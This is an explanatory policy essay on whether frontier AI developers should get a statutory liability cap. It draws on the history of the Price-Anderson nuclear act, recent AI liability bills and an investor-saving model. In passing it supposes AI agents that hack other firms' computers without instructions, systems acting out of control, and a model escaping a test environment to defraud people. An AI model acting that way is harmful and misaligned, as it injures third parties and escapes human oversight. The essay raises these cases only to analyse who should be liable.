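# Do frontier AI developers need a liability cap? The infant-industry argument from nuclear power

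## What nuclear liability caps do and why they were called necessary

A liability cap is a statutory limit on the total damages a company can owe for one event. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed for nuclear power in 1957, three years after another statute opened the field to private companies. Electric utilities and equipment makers feared that one bad accident would ruin them, and insurers offered only a small part of the coverage such an accident might require. Congress limited what the companies could owe and promised public money for part of the damage to attract private investment.

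The reasoning is a version of the infant-industry argument, which holds that a young industry deserves temporary public protection because it will later survive without it and repay the cost. The argument could also apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which raise money without a statutory liability cap. Whether it applies depends on what a cap does and on what Congress heard in 1957.

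### The legal terms

Nuclear liability law mostly concerns third-party liability, which is a company's responsibility for harm to people who have no contract with it, such as a family living downwind of a reactor. This is separate from any damages the company owes its customers over what it sold them.

To win a lawsuit, an injured person normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the harm, its cost and its cause, and the company pays however careful it was. A cap limits only how much the company can owe, so a statute can make liability both strict and capped. Channeling directs all claims to one party, usually the operator, even if the reactor's designer or the maker of a valve caused the accident. Victims then have one party to pursue, and the valve maker does not need to insure itself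 against a meltdown.

Victims may collect much less than a court awards them. Every insurance policy has a limit, above which the insurer owes nothing. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that writes all nuclear liability policies in the United States, offers at most $500 million per site. According to *Insurance*, the pool's description of its policies, that is a lifetime total for the site. A company can also own its insurer, called a captive insurer, but this is a form of self-insurance. Once the insurance runs out, victims can collect only from the company's own assets, because shareholders have limited liability and can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

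A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets and insurance. If it could cause more damage than that, it is judgment-proof for the excess, and the threat of liability does not fully deter it. In this sense, bankruptcy already caps every corporation's liability, and a statutory cap matters mainly when it is lower.

### Four rules that share out losses differently

People who discuss "liability protection" tend to group a cap with three other arrangements. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to outsiders, and the company responsible has $3 billion in assets and $1 billion in insurance. Without a special rule, it owes the full $10 billion, pays $4 billion and goes bankrupt, leaving the victims to bear the other $6 billion.

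If a company with $4 billion in assets caused $10 billion of harm, a $2 billion liability cap would keep it solvent and leave the victims with $8 billion of uncompensated losses. A $5 billion cap would make no difference, because the company could pay only $4 billion. A liability shield, also called a safe harbor, removes liability altogether for a company that meets stated conditions, such as following an approved safety plan, so the victims bear the full loss.

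A government indemnity is a promise by the state to pay a company's damages. When it sits above layers that private parties cover, it is also called a government backstop. An indemnity can fully compensate victims, at the taxpayer's expense. The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors who run its nuclear sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts their liability limit at $16.6 billion per accident, all of which the government would ultimately pay. Indemnities and caps both invite moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, which falls on taxpayers under an indemnity and on victims under a cap.

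The last kind of limit is written into a customer contract. A software company's terms of service, for example, may limit what the company owes a customer to a year's fees. Such a clause binds only the customers who accepted it, so it doesn't limit claims by anyone else.

| Rule | Company and insurer pay | Government pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $4 billion | nothing | $6 billion |
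| Cap of $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing | $8 billion |
| Liability shield, conditions met | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |
| Indemnity for everything above the insurance | $1 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
| Limit in customer contracts | $4 billion | nothing | $6 billion |

Price-Anderson has always combined its liability cap with compulsory insurance and channeling, and in its early decades it also included a large indemnity. Citing it as a precedent for a cap alone leaves out the rest of the arrangement.

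### The Act of 1957 and its first amendments

To get a license to run a reactor under the Act, an operator had to show that it could pay claims up to a stated sum, and operators have always done so by buying insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that the consultancy ICF wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives the original figures. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million of damage from an accident, the most the market then offered, and the federal government would pay the next $500 million. Liability was capped at the total, $560 million (roughly $5 billion in 2019 dollars), and nobody had a legal duty to pay victims for damage above it. The operator itself paid only premiums and fees.

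The same cover extended to every firm that might be held liable for an accident. When a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the cover protected the plant's owners and operators and the companies that had supplied design, engineering, maintenance or equipment.

At first, many victims would have had to prove fault, because many states did not impose strict liability for nuclear accidents. A 1966 amendment removed this requirement for severe releases of radiation, which the statute calls "extraordinary nuclear occurrences." After such a release, operators waive their usual defenses, and a claimant has to prove only the injury or damage, the amount of the loss, and that the radioactive material caused the harm.

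Congress meant the federal layer to shrink. From 1965, any rise in private cover above $60 million cut the government's share by the same amount. In 1975 Congress added a second private layer of retrospective premiums, which every member of the industry owes only after one of them has an accident. In the statute's text, reproduced by OpenJurist, these are "premium charges deferred in whole or major part" until the damage exceeds the first layer. The charge was at most $5 million per reactor.

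The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. By then the split between industry and government funding had already changed a good deal. According to the case text on the legal site Leagle, an accident that used up the full $560 million would have cost the licensees of 63 reactors $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million plus $160 million of insurance covered the full $560 million, which ended the federal indemnity for large reactors.

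The cap had not changed in twenty-five years, and inflation had cut its value from about $5 billion to about $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars. The government's share had ended, but victims were left with a much smaller guarantee. In 1988 Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor and tied it to inflation, which brought the total above $7 billion.

### The Act in its present form

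Arceneaux and colleagues put the total at $13.4 billion for 2020, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at about $16.3 billion for 2025. The first layer rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's note *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). The NRC announced that increase shortly after making its five-yearly inflation adjustment to the second layer.

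| Layer | 1957 | 1978 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $450 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | none | $315 million (63 reactors, $5 million each) | $12.9 billion (94 reactors, $137.6 million each) | $15.8 billion (95 reactors, $165.9 million each) |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | $105 million | none | none |
| Cap per accident | $560 million | $560 million | $13.4 billion | $16.3 billion |

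The figures for 2020 and 2025 include a 5 percent surcharge, which operators owe only if the damage exceeds all other coverage. Without the surcharge, the retrospective premium is about $158 million per reactor.

The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.5 million a year per site, or 0.3 percent of the sum insured, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in 2025. Operators pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, so it consists of promises, with no money set aside. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service notes that this limit, which protects reactor owners from a sudden bill, could also slow payments to the public.

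The Act sets out a procedure for damage above the cap. The NRC surveys the damage and reports to Congress. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, payouts beyond 15 percent of it need the court's approval, so that early claimants do not use up the money. The President sends Congress a plan for "full and prompt compensation", and Congress decides what to do. The Act does not say where the money would come from. A future Congress could pay every victim in full, charge the nuclear industry, or do neither.

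Damage from a nuclear accident could exceed the present cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the worst cases that operators had modelled when applying to renew their licenses, which put offsite economic costs between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion. The top of that range is more than three times the cap, although the NRC considers such accidents very unlikely. The cap applies to each reactor accident, so the Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion if three reactors failed at one site, as they did at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Damage there came to more than $90 billion according to media reports cited by the Service, and more than $200 billion according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

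Every American claim since 1957 has stayed within the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island, the most expensive accident, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, at a time when that layer held $140 million. The record therefore shows that the insurance works for modest accidents, but it provides very little evidence about the retrospective premiums or the promise by Congress.

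Reactors below 100 megawatts still operate under something close to the 1957 design, with the same $560 million liability cap. They carry a small insurance policy (at most $74 million for a power reactor), and the federal government would pay damages above that, up to the cap.

### The case that industry put to Congress

In 1957, industry and government both thought a major accident very unlikely but admitted that they could not rule it out. If one happened, the claims would use up the insurance and then the utility's own assets. A utility's directors would therefore be risking the whole firm, including its coal plants and power lines, on a technology whose profits were uncertain. The Supreme Court later described the problem in the same way, saying that a company might owe far more than the industry and its insurers could together pay.

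*Accidents and Bookies* (2011), a commentary on the lower-court ruling that the Supreme Court overturned, cites a 1970s forecast of $1.7 billion in damages from a major accident at a fairly small reactor. The forecast, from the NRC-sponsored Rasmussen Report, was about twelve times what private insurers then offered and three times the Price-Anderson total.

Suppliers had more reason to worry than utilities did. A supplier earned only the price of its component, but without a limit on liability it would have risked all its assets on how that component performed in someone else's plant for decades. Utilities and suppliers both told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless it limited their liability. Francis McCune, a General Electric executive, testified on the subject in 1957, and industry witnesses repeated the message when the Act came up for extension in later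 decades.

Supporters also argued that the cap helped victims, because an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth only what the company has left. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents companies with an interest in keeping the Act, still argues that without it an accident could bankrupt the firm responsible and leave the injured with nothing. It adds that private suppliers would be "extremely reluctant" to do nuclear work for the government. On this view, victims exchange a large claim that may never be paid for a smaller sum that is certain. That was a reasonable trade in 1957, because $500 million of the sum was public money that victims could not have won by suing a utility. The trade is much worse for victims when a cap comes with no fund.

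It is hard to know how credible the threat to withdraw was. The firms making it stood to gain if Congress believed them, and because Congress granted the cap, nobody found out who would have built reactors without one. The Congressional Research Service, which has no stake in the matter, however, calls the limits "crucial" to establishing the industry in the 1950s.

Insurers were willing to cover some nuclear risk, contrary to the common account that they refused it at any price. Arceneaux and colleagues list why insurers disliked it: losses could be catastrophic, there was no record from which to predict them, and there were few reactors over which to spread the risk and few premiums to collect. So insurers formed pools, in which many companies each took a share of every policy, and the pools offered $60 million in coverage. But insurance capacity, the amount of money insurers are willing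 to put at risk on one kind of loss, fell short.

Private insurance has remained limited, with insurers offering slightly less cover in real terms in 2017 than in 1960, even though no accident in some sixty years of operation had used up the first layer. The $60 million of 1960 was worth $518 million in 2019 dollars, and the $450 million of 2017 was worth $469 million. The law requires operators of large reactors to carry the most cover available on reasonable terms, so these figures reflect what insurers will supply, not merely what operators choose to buy. Nearly all the growth in the cap has come from reactor operators promising to pay for one another's accidents.

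It is disputed whether nuclear power needed a cap, because some countries have had nuclear programs with unlimited operator liability. Japan set no cap in 1961, before its first commercial reactor, and went on to build one of the world's largest fleets, although the government had to provide money after Fukushima. West Germany and Switzerland removed their caps in the 1980s, when most of their reactors were already running or under construction, so they are better evidence that companies will keep operating without a cap than that they would have started without one.

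### The argument as a chain of premises

Any young and dangerous industry could make a general version of the 1957 argument for capping nuclear liability. The argument depends on all five of its premises. For instance, if investors are willing to fund the industry without a cap, the cap is unnecessary even if the other four premises are true.

1. Investors fear the tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. They fear it enough to keep their money out of projects they would otherwise fund.
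2. Insurers will not cover that risk. They may sell some cover, as the nuclear pools did, but far less than the damage that could occur.
3. A cap cures both problems. If the limit is close to what insurers (with or without the government) will put up, a company can insure nearly everything it could ever owe, and its investors no longer stake the whole firm on one accident.
4. The industry then matures. It builds up a safety record and earns enough to carry its own risks, and the protection can end. Congress gave the 1957 Act a term of ten years and has since extended it to 2065.
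5. Society gains more than it risks. The benefits of having the industry, or of having it sooner, outweigh the losses that the cap moves onto victims and taxpayers, which critics of Price-Anderson regard as a subsidy.

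## Who has sought to limit AI developers' liability, and on what grounds

In 1957, executives told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless Congress limited their liability. AI companies and some of their allies have also asked for legal protection, but in different forms and for different reasons. The value of that protection depends on how much liability developers face now.

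### Liability without a special statute

Congress has passed no general law on when an AI developer must pay for harm its model causes. Claims fall under ordinary tort law, the rules on compensation for private wrongs, which state courts have mostly made case by case.

A stranger injured by a model has three main ways to sue. She can allege negligence, but must prove that a careful developer would have tested the model further or restricted its use. She can claim under product liability law that the model was defective, if the court accepts that software is a product. Or she can argue that releasing the model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the developer strictly liable. Courts have long applied that rule to blasting, but extending it to software would be new.

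All three face the problem that someone else's actions usually come between the developer's conduct and the harm. If a criminal uses a model to design a pathogen, the developer will say that the criminal caused the deaths, and the plaintiffs will answer that the developer should have foreseen and blocked the misuse. If a bank deploys an AI agent that breaks into another firm's computers, the bank and the developer can blame each other, because the bank's instructions and the developer's training both shaped what the agent did.

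*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Legal experts in the article also doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to use. Hacking laws generally depend on a person's intent, and it isn't obvious whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions.

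The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a count in which cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, though the base must have been very low. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) mentions a suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Such cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they won't settle who pays when a model contributes to a thousand deaths.

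A developer's liability for a catastrophe could therefore range from almost nothing to the full damage, depending on questions no court has decided. A cap or shield could save the developer billions if courts would otherwise hold it liable, but would save it very little if they would hold the user liable instead.

### Illinois SB 3444

The most contested proposal was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. Under the bill, developers would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by covered models if they met certain conditions. It covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

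A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. So the shield was narrower than some coverage implied. If engineers at a power company had followed a model's bad advice and blacked out a state, the accident would probably have fallen outside the definition because people were involved. But the bill did cover engineered pandemics and AI systems acting out of control, the disasters that people worried about frontier AI discuss most.

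SB 3444 would have removed a developer's liability entirely once damage reached $1 billion, whereas a cap would have kept it liable up to a fixed amount, even in the worst accidents. A developer whose model did $900 million of damage would have faced ordinary liability for all of it, but at $1.1 billion it would have owed nothing. Under a $1 billion cap, it would have owed $900 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. Under SB 3444, a developer could therefore in principle have been better off if a bad accident got worse.

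The conditions were light. The developer must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", so one that was careless but not reckless would have kept its protection. It had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. These duties applied only if the developer reasonably foresaw a material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

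A developer with a similar protocol could also count as compliant by agreeing to follow the requirements under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's similar framework was also enough. A large developer already doing these things would have gained the shield with very little extra work.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that the bill set the bar "very low". She said liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil is an advocate, but the bill's text supports his complaint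 that it would have given developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a weak requirement.

OpenAI backed the bill. In April its spokesperson said that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting the technology reach people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

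A month later OpenAI changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report by the newsletter Transformer on written testimony to the Illinois Senate, in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been "silent" on the safe harbor.

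This is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which did not order developers to publish anything. The protocol and the report were conditions for obtaining the shield, and a developer that didn't want the shield could ignore them. Without the safe harbor, the bill contains almost nothing to support. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence that its position had changed. It endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that grew out of SB 3261, and Hashim reports in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* that its spokesperson promised to do everything possible to get that bill enacted. Hashim allows that the company may have come to see the stakes differently, or that its head of public affairs may simply have been "reading the room".

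The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22 with no recorded vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 315 passed instead, and the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). It requires large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. It does not give victims a new right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), so state agencies will enforce it. Victims of an AI catastrophe in Illinois would have to rely on ordinary tort claims, which SB 3444 would have taken away.

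### Protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, proposed a more careful liability shield in a paper on the private governance of frontier AI. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and yearly audits. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when customers misused its models to harm others.

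Ball's shield would have been much narrower in some respects than the one in Illinois's SB 3444. It would not have protected a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one that lost control of its own system, and the private body could have withdrawn it for non-compliance. If a model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people, Ball thinks the developer could and probably should be liable. SB 3444 would have protected the developer in that case if the losses reached $1 billion.

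He also suggested that the shield might apply only below some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer might get a presumption that it had acted with reasonable care, or no protection at all. This is the reverse of the Illinois design. It keeps liability in place for the disasters a cap is meant to address, so it would do little to reassure a developer worried about a $10 billion judgment.

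His main argument was that providers of general-purpose technology aren't normally liable for their customers' crimes. If someone commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues the power company because a burglar used an electric drill. The comparison is partly fair, but AI developers have more control than a power company because they can train a model to refuse certain requests and watch for dangerous use. Even SB 3444 asked developers to describe how they would monitor deployed models for critical harm.

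California considered a weaker form of the same bargain. According to BillTrack50's summary, the 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 would have given developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in civil cases if a private standards body had certified the model. A court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiff proved otherwise. This is much less protection than a liability shield, because a victim with strong evidence of carelessness could still have won full damages. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would mostly have made the certificate strong evidence for the defense. It would have mattered much less under strict liability.

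That version stalled in committee in May 2025. The bill came back in a different form, and the governor approved it on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, with rules on their expertise and independence. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, lists these features and working groups on safety standards, but no protection from liability. By that description, California kept the certification and dropped the liability protection that came with it. A developer could still use a good assessment in court as evidence of care, as it could with any outside audit.

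### The reasons supporters gave

None of the frontier AI developers' supporters discussed here argued that investors were holding back. They presumably would have if the developers were in the position of the 1957 utilities.

OpenAI cited getting the technology to people and businesses, harmonizing state rules with national ones, and making sure that the United States "continues to lead". SB 3444 has no findings about investment. It would have expired if the federal government adopted overlapping safety requirements, whether or not developers could by then bear their own risks. That makes sense if the problem is inconsistent state laws. A law meant to protect a young industry until it matured would have ended on different terms, such as the ten-year limit in the 1957 Act.

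Ball also wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules, and he thought private bodies would keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. He regarded his system as temporary, to be replaced once the transition to advanced AI had settled down, and to that extent it looks like protection for an infant industry. But he thought the knowledge needed to regulate AI well was immature, and he did not claim that the companies were short of money. Supporters of the 2025 California bill made a similar case about flexible standards and innovation.

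CSIS makes the argument closest to the nuclear one. It proposes that Congress prepare a "layered, Price-Anderson-style federal backstop" for AI losses too large and too widespread for private insurers, and hold it in reserve while other measures improve the data that insurers need. CSIS is responding to insurers' moves to exclude AI from standard business policies. It expects many companies to treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, and it points out that China is using state insurance policy to speed up adoption.

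This is a version of the second premise of the 1957 argument, that insurers will not cover the risk. But CSIS is mainly worried about customers, such as a bank or manufacturer that wants to use AI and cannot get cover. A cap on the developer's liability would not help that bank and might make things worse for it, because people harmed by the bank's AI agent would have more reason to pursue the bank. A backstop that paid for losses, whoever bore them, could help both the developer and the bank.

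CSIS also recommends a federal qualification scheme modeled on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law for makers of anti-terrorism products. That law caps the liability of an approved product's maker at the amount of insurance the government requires it to carry. An AI version that kept this feature would cap developers' liability. Some legal scholars have also proposed pairing a cap with compulsory insurance, but no bill described here combines the two.

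| Proposal | Kind of protection | Main reasons given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield for the largest harms | Access to AI, consistent rules, American leadership | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| Ball's certification plan | Shield for customer misuse | Platforms should not answer for users' crimes; better standards | Proposal only |
| California SB 813 (2025) | Evidentiary presumption | Flexible standards, innovation | Stalled in committee |
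| California SB 813 (signed 2026) | None listed by its author | Independent assessment | Takes effect January 2027 |
| CSIS plan | Government backstop, possibly a cap | Insurable AI, faster adoption, China | Proposal only |

AI companies may worry about losing investors without saying so, since a company raising billions has good reason not to announce that lawsuits might ruin it. But nuclear companies had the same reason to keep quiet in 1957, and they raised the risk anyway because they wanted Congress to act. If liability were keeping AI investors away, lobbyists for a liability shield would have little reason to leave out their best argument.

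### What the Treasury Secretary said the labs wanted

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he said the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. He said the companies wanted to slow down together, but only with a liability waiver.

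Bessent was speaking days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow AI development. FedScoop reports that Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked out voluntary standards. Competitors who agree on how fast to release products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei most likely wanted companies to be able to discuss safety without being sued for doing so. This is a much smaller request than a liability cap or shield, because such a waiver would leave developers fully liable to people their models harmed.

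Bessent's claim about what the labs were asking for in September was at best out of date, and it was wrong as an account of Amodei's essay. He could have cited OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which was a real attempt to remove liability for harm, but OpenAI had disowned that part of the bill four months earlier, and Anthropic had opposed it from the start.

Even so, his own position shows how the politics have changed since 1957. Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. In October the administration's new AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" for incidents involving their models. Officials who don't want to regulate AI have to rely on liability instead, and a shield would leave them with neither. But liability law is so unsettled that nobody knows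 when a court would award damages, so the threat of them gives companies little guidance.

### Proposals to increase liability

Others want to settle the law in victims' favor. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The thresholds in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) are similar to those in SB 3444. They include 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, and they apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute adds 500 serious injuries and significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and it would count harm over any twelve months as well as in a single event. A developer that met SB 3444's conditions would not be liable for the worst AI disasters, whereas the model bill would make it liable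 automatically.

The Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the company holds the evidence about its training and safety decisions. Under its bill, a victim would not need to prove a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defense that the model had "acted on its own". Developers that release a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by later versions.

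The bill also borrows from nuclear law by making only frontier developers liable. Deployers, users, universities and infrastructure providers would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to make others pay on their behalf. This is close to channeling, except that several developers in the chain could share the liability. Price-Anderson combines channeling with compulsory insurance and a cap, but the Institute's summary of the bill includes neither, so someone with a strong legal claim could not collect the full amount from a developer without enough assets.

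In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has circulated a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it would create a federal right to sue developers when AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. State law would stay in force. To decide when developers are liable, the draft uses nearly the same test that SB 3444 used to decide when they were protected, which was whether the model's conduct would have been a crime for a human. Judging the conduct as though a person had done it avoids, at least in part, the question of whose intent counts when an agent acts alone.

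Republicans have also backed liability for AI developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups Trahan's draft CLAIM Act with the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The law firm describes both mainly as ways to hold developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, a narrower account of the CLAIM Act than the National Law Review's. In the same session as SB 3444, Illinois legislators also had before them the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, which would treat AI systems as products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

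### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities allow Democrats to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. According to the National Law Review, oversight will probably come first, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 campaign. Democrats also disagree among themselves about liability.

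A federal liability shield looks less likely than it did in the spring. Leading Democrats want federal AI rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on safety audits and incident reports, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Developers who wanted a single national standard to replace state ones will probably not get it from this Congress. Bessent's testimony suggests that a bill meant mainly to excuse developers from damages would also struggle to win White House support.

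New liability is more plausible, though far from certain. Hawley's involvement shows that it can attract Republican votes, and administration officials who praise liability as the alternative to regulation would have some trouble explaining a veto of a bill that clarifies it. If Congress passed something like the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers would have a much better argument for a cap, because investors would face a definite duty to pay for a catastrophe. Nuclear law has combined easier claims with a cap since the 1966 amendment.

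## What a cap would be worth to investors and cost to victims

Investors would gain the most from a cap if the law were settled against the developers, so that a company whose model caused a catastrophe owed its victims the full amount of the damage. Their gain would depend on the size of the damage, what the company owns, where Congress sets the limit and how likely the disaster is.

### What the company pays

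Let L be the damage and W the company's collectible assets, meaning everything victims could recover from it, including insurance. Without a cap, the company pays the smaller of the two, min(L, W). It pays in full if L is less than W, but if L is more than W, it pays W and goes bankrupt.

Now let Congress set a cap, C. A company that can afford it pays the smaller of the damage and the cap, min(L, C). But a company that owns less than C still can't pay more than W, so the general expression is min(L, C, W). The owners' saving is the difference between the two bills:

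saving = min(L, W) − min(L, C, W)

A cap saves owners money only when both the damage L and the company's assets W exceed the cap C. The saving is then min(L, W) − C.

Victims lose exactly what owners save, unless a third party, such as the government or the rest of the industry, makes up some of the difference. Without the cap victims would collect min(L, W), and with it they collect C. In general, the owners' saving equals the victims' loss plus whatever third parties pay. Multiplying each amount by p, the yearly probability of the disaster, gives its yearly average.

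### A developer worth $1 trillion

Suppose a developer has a market value of $1 trillion and collectible assets of $300 billion. The collectible amount is lower because much of a company's market value comes from expected future profits, which may vanish after a disaster and which victims can't easily seize. In this example, the cap is $15 billion, close to the $15.5 billion that the Congressional Research Service gives for nuclear accidents before the surcharge. The developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage.

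Without a cap, the company pays $300 billion and the victims bear $700 billion. The cap cuts the company's payment to $15 billion and raises the victims' losses to $985 billion. This saves the owners $285 billion if the disaster happens, which averages out to $285 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of the company's value. Someone with a $10 billion stake would gain $2.85 million a year on average.

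A cap that added five percentage points to a developer's returns would plainly matter to investors. In its 2008 study of nuclear power, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that lenders to a new power plant would want a return of 8 percent and shareholders 14 percent. Five points is most of the extra return that investors would want for owning a plant rather than lending to it.

To do that, the cap would have to save the company's owners $50 billion a year. It saves them $285 billion per disaster, so the chance of a disaster would have to be about 17.5 percent a year.

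| Yearly probability of the disaster | Owners' expected saving per year | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $28.5 million | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $285 million | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | $2.85 billion | 0.3% |
| 17.5 in 100 | $50 billion | 5% |

If the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster were 17.5 percent a year, one would be more likely than not within four years. A government that believed this would have much more reason to stop the company than to cap its liability.

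Changing the other numbers doesn't make the cap much more valuable to the owners. A bigger disaster makes no difference to them, because the company is already bankrupt at $300 billion of damage. A smaller one makes the cap less valuable: at $100 billion of damage it saves $85 billion, and at $15 billion it saves nothing. Even a complete liability shield, which is a cap of zero, would save only $300 million a year instead of $285 million. The remaining $15 billion of liability matters little to owners this rich, but it is all the money victims get from the company under the cap.

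The victims' expected loss is also $285 million a year. A family with $100,000 of damage would collect $30,000 without the cap and $1,500 with it, assuming all claims were paid in proportion. The cap therefore moves the loss from shareholders, who can spread it because they mostly own shares in many other companies, to victims, who mostly can't.

### A start-up

A start-up with only $0.5 billion in collectible assets that caused the same disaster would pay $0.5 billion and close, with or without a $15 billion cap. The cap is worth nothing to its owners because limited liability already protects them. Only a cap below $0.5 billion would help them. A cap of $0.1 billion would save them $0.4 billion in a disaster, or an average of $400,000 a year.

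Some real developers look like the trillion-dollar company and others like the start-up. Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) which of them a $20 billion judgment would ruin. He chose $20 billion because it seemed to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could almost certainly pay. The start-ups probably could not, because most of their assets were software, reputation and know-how, which lose much of their value in bankruptcy. Their engineers could also leave for competitors, since California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if investors weren't scared off. His figures are from mid-2025 and are out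 of date for the largest of these companies.

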